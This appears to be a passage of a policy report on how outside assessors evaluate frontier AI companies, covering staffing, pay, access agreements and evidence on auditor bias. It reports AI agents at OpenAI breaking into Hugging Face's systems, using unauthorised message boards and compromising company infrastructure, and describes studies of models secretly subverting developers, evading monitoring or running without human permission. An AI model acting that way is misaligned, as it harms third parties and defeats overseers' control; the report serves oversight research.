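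Those PhD figures stop in 2020. A later study, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, follows careers over about a decade using OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications. It finds a significant flow of top researchers into industry, particularly to the big technology firms. Young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move, and their research tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards. Part of that decline may only mean that companies publish less of their best work, in which case the knowledge exists but outsiders can't read it.

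The loop is a plausible explanation for the shortage, and there is evidence for each step, but nobody has shown how much compute contributed to researchers' move to industry. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* lists data and skilled people alongside computing power among industry's advantages, and high pay presumably attracts researchers too.

Several leaders of the main assessors came from the companies. Barnes worked at DeepMind and spent three years at OpenAI before founding METR. At the UK AI Security Institute, the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Such recruits bring some knowledge out of the companies, which slows the loop down, but that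 knowledge is soon out of date. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose by 62% between September and October, so someone who left in the spring has missed a large change in how the work is done.

### How many assessors there are

METR had 20 employees soon after it became independent in December 2023. In November 2026, it listed 25 technical staff and 7 operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams. Its income has grown much faster than its staff. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 (CNBC, 2026), compared with the $71 million committed in six months of 2026.

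METR's size limits how many companies it can examine closely. Its inside study of Anthropic took four researchers. A team of four at each of the five companies it has worked with (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) would require 20 people, leaving five of the listed technical staff for all other work.

Some kinds of evaluation can grow faster. Vals AI, a for-profit startup that tests models on industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. It can presumably hire from a wider pool than a nonprofit looking for people with frontier research experience. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". That may be true of much of the field, even if it is no longer true of METR.

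UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, about four times as many as METR. If the few dozen evaluation organisations that Freedman counted averaged 20 technical people each, the worldwide total would still be under a thousand. The companies are also competing for these people. OpenAI's documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly through new hires. The extra work is probably good for OpenAI's models, but the hiring may leave fewer people to check them from outside.

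### Pay, shares and other ties

In March 2026, METR offered base pay of $285,548 to $503,116 for research posts, and possibly much more for exceptional people. An earlier advertisement, *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, gave a range of $250,000 to $450,000. METR's careers page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI companies.

The larger gap is probably in shares. In a 2023 notice, METR compared its pay with that of technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area "excluding equity", and as a nonprofit, it has no equity to give. Companies usually hand over promised shares in instalments, and employees who leave forfeit the rest. Suppose a company and a nonprofit both offer a researcher a salary of $500,000, but the company has also promised her shares worth $2 million over four years. If she moved to the nonprofit after one year, she would lose $1.5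 million, and more if the share price rose. Cash offers can also be large, even outside the frontier companies. Forbes reported that Mercor, which supplies them with training data, was offering signing bonuses of $500,000, $1 million and sometimes $2 million.

A government institute would have trouble matching even METR's salaries. Paying 100 technical staff about $394,000 each, the middle of METR's range, would cost roughly £30 million a year at $1.33 to the pound. That is nearly half of UK AISI's annual funding of £66 million, before paying any other staff. But UK AISI can offer early access to new models and priority use of a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. If compute attracts researchers to companies, enough of it should also attract some of them to a public body.

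People who do move bring obligations and interests with them. Former employees may still own vested shares, whose value could fall if an assessment went badly for the company. They may also hope to return to an industry with few employers. METR refuses donations made by or at the direction of frontier companies' employees, but this doesn't remove the influence of friendships. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to stand aside under the rules for accountants. But a career in a company does not always produce loyalty to it. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of the most openly critical employees at OpenAI.

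Confidentiality terms can also prevent people from sharing what they know, even when they are willing to. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, employees who have read about the case may well be more careful about what they tell outside evaluators.

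### Could other experts do it?

Many questions about AI can be investigated without people who can build agents or read a model's internal states. Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios that most people meet AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that deploy it. To find out whether a bank's system treats its customers fairly, or whether an AI tool puts clerks out of work, an investigator mainly needs experience with lending or labour markets and a sound research design. Universities and statistical agencies employ many people with that experience, so a shortage of frontier AI researchers is not a good reason to leave such questions uninvestigated.

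These experts would still need some technical help. A labour economist has to know which workers used which model, for what tasks, and whether the company changed the model halfway through her study. An engineer could help her with the last point, but the company often holds the usage records. Naam's analysis suggests how much a researcher can do with data alone. He drew on figures that OpenAI and Google had released, and used little from Anthropic because it had not published equally detailed data. So for social and economic questions, records are more often scarce than people are. This is much less true of hacking, biological weapons or a model's behaviour during training, where an expert in the field usually needs a skilled evaluator to work with her.

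### Could AI agents do it?

The shortage would also matter less if AI agents could do the assessors' work. Anthropic has been trying this since at least 2025, when it built three auditing agents, according to Techzine. One investigated a model freely with interpretability and analysis tools, another ran structured behavioural tests, and the third wrote prompts to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic tested them on models it had deliberately given hidden flaws. When it combined the findings of several agents, they uncovered up to 42% of the flaws. They had trouble with flaws that were subtle or appeared only in particular contexts, and people still had to validate the results.

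Agents have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. But someone has to check which attempts succeeded. If a task would take an assessor three hours and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, delegating it saves her time on average only if checking takes less than 46% of three hours, or about 83 minutes. This assumes that failed attempts leave nothing she can use.

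Agents are still poor at deciding what to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest capability tests, some of which required judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In March, METR mainly needed to hire people to build, improve and run its existing evaluations, which is closer to what agents do well. Agents may therefore relieve some of the shortage of engineers, but not the shortage of people who can think of a good test.

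An assessor who uses the best agents may also rely on the company she is assessing. METR uses the companies' free tokens for its own engineering as well as for tests. In its study of the cost of AI research, METR had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 estimate how many hours people had spent on past improvements, then used the estimate in rating six models, some of them also Anthropic's. An overestimate would have made human work look more expensive and every AI agent look better. METR also interviewed two of the people who had done the work, and both methods gave about 16 hours per 1% of improvement, though METR calls the resulting cost very uncertain.

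An assessor can reduce this dependence by using a rival company's model, but the rival has its own interests. If she ran an open-weight model on her own machines, she would depend on neither company. She would then have to test whether it audits well enough, for example by planting flaws in another model and counting how many it catches. Designing convincing flaws takes the same kind of judgment that METR's staff found missing from the models' evaluations.

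## What do companies let outside assessors see, run and publish?

Anyone can test a released model by opening an account, but the terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around the model's safeguards, which safety testers often have to do. Testers can lose their accounts if the company's abuse filters flag them. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen got Midjourney's image generator to produce close copies of film stills, and the company banned him.

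*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. A company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by their prompts, so universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for people in advance, and anyone who lost an account could appeal to an independent reviewer. Some companies already gave selected researchers special access, but Longpre and colleagues thought this a poor substitute, partly because these access programs weren't independent of the companies. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

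In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a legal exemption for people who bypass access controls to study generative AI. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from the platforms' control over accounts, which the copyright rule on bypassing controls doesn't govern. In March 2025 *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, written by many of the same researchers, was still calling for legal safe harbours.

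Researchers who work without a company's invitation choose their own questions, fund their own work and publish what they like. However, they see only what customers see, and the company can end their work by closing their accounts.

### Four companies and a silent exit

Invited assessors see more but usually give up some control in return. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models, in which outside teams apply their own methods. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report, so METR could see what the public would not.

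In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader assessment by METR, published in May as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start running on their own, without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Companies often show customers only a summary of this reasoning. The four companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

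METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

A company could withdraw without anyone announcing it until it had approved some of its non-public information for the public report. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings about itself and then withdrawn. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether any others dropped out.

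The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It let companies exit silently and pushed back on relatively few redactions, partly to protect its working relationships with them.

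These terms did not carry over to METR's next report, published about six weeks later, which OpenAI could have blocked. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR says this was because the information was sensitive. It had access to the final model with raw chains of thought, and to a version without the usual guardrails.

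### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt was at Redwood Research, on contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

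On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models had taken part, what instructions the agents had received and whether the agents had hidden their actions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had published the day before. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour.

All other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much damage the agents had done to security, and how good the company's own investigation and planned remedies were. The investigators also could not ask how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July,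 but both matters were outside the investigators' remit. The agreed questions were mostly about the agents' behaviour and left out several about OpenAI's own conduct.

The investigation was planned for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August, for two days each time, and gave them more data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. By the third visit they also had 1,196 chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. Wijk and colleagues say the extra visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly. The report would have been weaker after only two days, and the investigators could not have extended their work without OpenAI's agreement.

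The investigators talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it left the investigators with only the records of what the model had already done.

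The three investigators could publish the scope and general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. A statement like this helps readers see whether the investigators think the gaps matter.

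### What free credits pay for

The investigators took no fee from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 in free credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly to analyse the transcripts. Few outside groups could have paid that much for six days' work, though METR probably could have after its recent fundraising.

But METR couldn't have bought everything it needed at list price. OpenAI initially let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and later to 400 million. Its cybersecurity filters also interfered with the work at first, presumably because an analysis of hacking resembles hacking, and OpenAI gave the investigators access without those filters. Wijk and colleagues call this crucial. A grant in place of free credits would remove the financial dependence, but an assessor who uses a company's model would still need the company's permission to work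 quickly or without filters.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that METR also uses company tokens for its own research and engineering, so its dependence extends beyond any single assessment. If a company withdrew its tokens after a dispute, METR might have to slow down or pay for projects unrelated to that company.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. After some weeks of negotiating the terms, Anthropic announced three levels of access on 15 October.

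Assessors at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second level, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the assessors can challenge these in public. Assessors at the third level have similar publication rights, and their access is like an employee's.

METR is at the third level. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company set the categories of redaction in advance and encourages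 its employees to share information with the METR team. The team must not share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

What falls into the redaction categories matters more than how many there are. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was published with heavy redactions, though METR began it well before the announcement and its terms may have differed.

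SecureBio is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic may widen SecureBio's rights later. The case for secrecy is strong in this field because a careless sentence could help someone build a weapon, but a right of redaction would be enough for Anthropic to remove such a sentence. A right of approval goes further because it lets the company hold back the whole review.

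Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Its arrangement is at an early stage and gives it less access and weaker publication rights than METR has. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. METR, by contrast, is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropies and public bodies, including UK AISI.

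According to Clubic, Anthropic's requirements for an embedded evaluator include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. A subsidiary of a billion-dollar partner seems unlikely to meet the second requirement, unless Anthropic applies it only at the higher levels.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's promise the same day. On 16 November his company announced agreements with four assessors and linked them to its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each assessor will do. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire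 will analyse the internal states of models during training.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them at length (he is the blogger thezvi). A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It will check four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
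- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- A model's reasoning would reveal an attempt.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, along with versions saved during training. It will also provide relevant training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour, and the tools and compute for Apollo's own tests. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* adds that OpenAI may restrict access for security or technical reasons, or to protect intellectual property.

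OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. Readers could therefore see an unfavourable conclusion without most of the evidence for it, though they would know from Apollo's explanation that the evidence existed.

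Employee interviews have stricter terms. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If an engineer mentioned that her team had skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo would have to find a record of this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken claims, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish evidence that exists only in people's memories.

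METR has more freedom to choose its questions. It will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run and agreed the access with METR, but within those limits METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. The monitoring work has a precedent. According to METR's list of publications, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR published the results in October.

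Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which is some evidence of its independence.

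### The terms side by side

Neither ITPro's account of OpenAI's agreements nor NDTV's account of Anthropic's states any fees or rules for ending the work early. Both programmes are voluntary, so each company can presumably stop cooperating if it is willing to accept the bad publicity.

| Arrangement | Who chose the question | What the assessor can see and run | Compute and pay | Who can redact or block | Who can end it |
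|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvited researcher | The researcher | Released models, as a customer | Pays for everything herself | Nobody | The company, by closing her account |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR | Internal models, raw reasoning, non-public answers | Companies gave model access; no fee | Each company can redact its own information but not block the report | Each company, for its own part, silently |
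| Hugging Face investigation | METR and OpenAI; OpenAI set the dates | About 1,300 transcripts, message records, nine researchers; not the main model | About $400,000 in free credits; no fee | OpenAI, for anything non-public except scope and terms | OpenAI, which decided on further visits |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, on risks, incidents and practices | Roughly what the company's risk teams see, with three exceptions | Anthropic's hardware and systems; no fee | Anthropic can redact in fixed categories; METR can object publicly | Presumably Anthropic |
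| SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited to one chapter of a company report | Material for a narrow review | Not given | Anthropic must approve publication | Presumably Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims set out in advance | Selected models, training data, test and monitoring records, approved staff | OpenAI supplies compute; fee not given | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not for being unfavourable | Presumably OpenAI |

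The uninvited researcher has the most control over publication and the least access. Among the invited assessors, though, those with more access don't have less control. METR at Anthropic has the widest access in the table and some of the strongest publication rights, while SecureBio has little of either. If companies granted publication rights in exchange for seeing less, the assessors with the least access would have the strongest rights. Bargaining power may explain more of the pattern. METR is well known, has its own money and can refuse a company's terms, whereas a smaller group may have to accept them.

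### Employees who talk to assessors

Assessors learn much from employees, who know which records exist and which concerns were never written down. Such conversations are part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers give very different explanations.

ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reprints a statement giving OpenAI's version of events. Besides the policy violations, the company claimed to have uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in their open letter, and it denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. *The Wall Street Journal*, in an account reprinted in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking information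 about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. According to the account, OpenAI's security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with him on Signal, a messaging app. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The outside researcher was Greenblatt, one of the three Hugging Face investigators. He denies leaking any confidential information to The Information, the news site whose story prompted OpenAI's inquiry.

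The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

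Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had shared a proposal with Greenblatt after removing company secrets and getting permission to discuss it with him. Wang said OpenAI's reason in her case was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

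OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't settle this. In both accounts, informal contact with an outside assessor played a part. Korbak has asked companies for clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors, and METR has proposed private staff interviews as a standard term.

Apollo's agreement, announced about six weeks after the dismissals, does contain clear rules. Apollo can talk to certain employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. Approved staff are probably safer than Korbak was, because they have the company's permission. But an unapproved employee can't report a problem to Apollo without OpenAI finding out that she has made contact.

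### Does this amount to "employee-like access"?

Altman had promised that evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

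OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to people not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

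The critics seem right about the wording of the promise. Someone who can't read the company's messages and needs approval to talk to colleagues doesn't have access like an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is also glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors and gave them useful work when nobody was forcing it to. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to employee-like access, even with three kinds of information off limits.

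Whether the narrower access is enough depends on the task. To check whether training encouraged subversion, Apollo needs training data and saved versions of the model far more than it needs Slack. But reading engineers' complaints to one another on Slack would greatly help it discover a problem that OpenAI hasn't listed.

### Why companies hold information back

Trade secrets are the reason given most often for limiting what assessors can see. Assessors may also work for rivals, as METR does, and Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture because it fears leaks through them. Details of Anthropic's training methods and computing power are also commercial secrets. At OpenAI, Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property during the Hugging Face investigation, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't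 get enough access.

This reason is legitimate, but it often applies to the evidence an assessor most needs. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that disputes and redactions arise because information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks. For example, the researchers OpenAI dismissed had been warning that new architectures could make models harder to understand and control. An assessor who can't see the architecture may have trouble telling whether a company has adopted such a design. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural information, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, but the company decides when they do.

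The case for withholding customer data and legal advice is simpler. People who confide in a chatbot haven't agreed to let a nonprofit read their conversations, and a company needs to consult its lawyers in private. But withholding those conversations also deprives assessors of some of the best evidence of how the product affects its users.

Companies also have to worry about theft. Anyone who copied a model's weights, the parameters that make it work, could run the model without the company's safeguards. Each outsider with access gives thieves another person to target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident, but a company could reasonably worry that similar attacks would put its weights at risk if METR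 held them.

Security concerns are a good reason to make assessors work on company premises and hardware, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. They are a weaker reason to keep assessors off approved machines once they are on site, or to redact findings that would not help a thief or an attacker. Companies have to justify those restrictions mainly on grounds of commercial secrecy.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and decide what those evaluators may see.

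### Models that need no permission

Assessors of an open-weight model avoid most of these negotiations. Once an assessor has downloaded the model, she can choose her own questions, study its internal states, train it further and publish without the developer's approval. No one can withdraw her copy, whereas OpenAI could withdraw the model that attacked Hugging Face. If she has enough hardware to run the model, she doesn't need free credits.

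Assessors have used this freedom less than one might expect. METR lists fifteen model evaluations, and only three had no company involvement. All three covered Chinese open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and the last appeared in June 2025. METR occasionally evaluates other models on its own after release, but the list suggests that it has focused on the most capable models, which companies mostly keep closed.

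An outsider with a model's weights can also answer only some questions about it. If OpenAI published the weights of the models that Apollo is to assess, an outsider with enough hardware could test the claim that strong tests don't bring out subversion. She could also do much of the work on whether a model's reasoning would reveal subversion. But she would still want the training data and records to find out what training had encouraged, and she couldn't check whether the models had attempted subversion inside OpenAI without the company's logs.

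Outsiders also can't tell from a model's weights how carefully the company tested it before release. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025 for anyone to download. METR reviewed the experiments behind the company's risk assessment of these models, but still needed OpenAI's cooperation to do so.

Results from one developer's model may not hold for another's. An assessor who finds that a DeepSeek model hides its mistakes has good reason to test Claude for the same behaviour, but has not shown that Claude does it. Open-weight models are most useful for developing methods, training new assessors and studying risks that arise because anyone can run or alter a model. They are much less useful for checking claims by a company like Anthropic about misalignment in its own closed models.

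## Does depending on a company change what an assessor reports?

An invited assessor needs the company's permission for much of what she sees, runs and publishes. This gives the company ways to influence her report, but it doesn't show that the report changes. To find out, someone has to define the signs of a distorted report and then check actual reports for them.

### Six ways it could happen

The most obvious way assessors depend on companies is for fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add reliance on one client, shares that former company staff often can't sell yet, and later jobs at the companies assessed. The agreements in the previous section suggest other forms of dependence, involving access and publication.

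| Channel | What a biased result would look like | How someone could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Scores just on the safe side of a threshold, or mild wording for bad results | A second assessor with a different funder repeats a random sample of the tests |
| Renewal of access | Problems that the assessor raises in private but leaves out in public | Compare her private and public reports, or her reports on closed models with those on open-weight ones |
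| Selection of friendly assessors | Honest reports, but only from people who tend to find little | Give the same model to assessors drawn by lot |
| Narrow scope | Correct answers to harmless questions | Compare the agreed questions with a list written before the negotiation |
| Redaction | Conclusions that sound safer than the full evidence | Let a third party read both versions |
| Careers and equity | Assessors with shares or job hopes report fewer problems than colleagues do | Have several people judge the same transcripts separately, and publish their interests |

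Fees and shares could bias an assessor's judgement, perhaps without her noticing. Selection, scope and redaction can mislead readers even if she is completely honest, and checking her report for errors wouldn't reveal the problem.

Some of these comparisons are already possible. METR published its questions about the Hugging Face attack the day before it agreed on a scope with OpenAI, so anyone can see which questions the investigation left out. But only METR and the companies can compare its private reports with its public ones. The pressure to keep access is also hard to observe from outside. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR once had compute credits from several companies but no formal access commitments, so a company could have let the relationship lapse without breaking a promise.

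Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron as a warning. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. A single scandal can't show how much the fees contributed. Measuring that requires changing auditors' incentives and seeing whether their reports change.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits that the four economists ran with the state pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

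Since 1996 the state had required its dirtiest plants to submit a yearly audit. Private auditors visited each plant in three seasons of the year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

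But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while a full audit cost about 40,000 to carry out, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

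- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely her readings matched the colleges' readings, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

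Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old rules, purely for measurement. The researchers could then compare two readings of the same pollutant at the same plant.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
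| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The new rules removed most of the false reporting, though the auditors' readings still bunched a little below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that under the new rules it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. The improvement therefore came from the same firms reporting more honestly when they had less to lose by it, not from better auditors joining the programme. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to reform auditing.

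The plants responded too, cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from changing who paid, because all four changes were introduced together. Two findings hint that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered in their own right. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, and audit firms that had recently had a reading rechecked became more accurate even at plants under the old rules. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another, since a plant could get around random assignment with a side payment if nobody checked the readings. A reform of AI auditing that changed only who pays might therefore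 achieve much less.

### Drug trials and bond ratings

Drug companies often pay for trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 systematic review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The evidence was too limited to show whether sponsorship affected reported harms.

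The sponsored studies were no worse than the others by the usual measures of quality. They did about as well on randomisation and on reporting all their outcomes, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. The reviewers conclude that sponsored studies have a bias that standard checks miss. One possible source is the choice of question, because a faultless trial can still compare a new drug with a weak rival. Some of the bias may also be in the writing, since the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did.

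However, sponsors were not assigned to drugs at random, and companies may mainly pay for trials of products they already expect to work. The review's claim that sponsorship "leads to" better results is therefore stronger than the comparison supports. The finding still gives AI assessors a reason to worry about the scope of their work as well as their fees.

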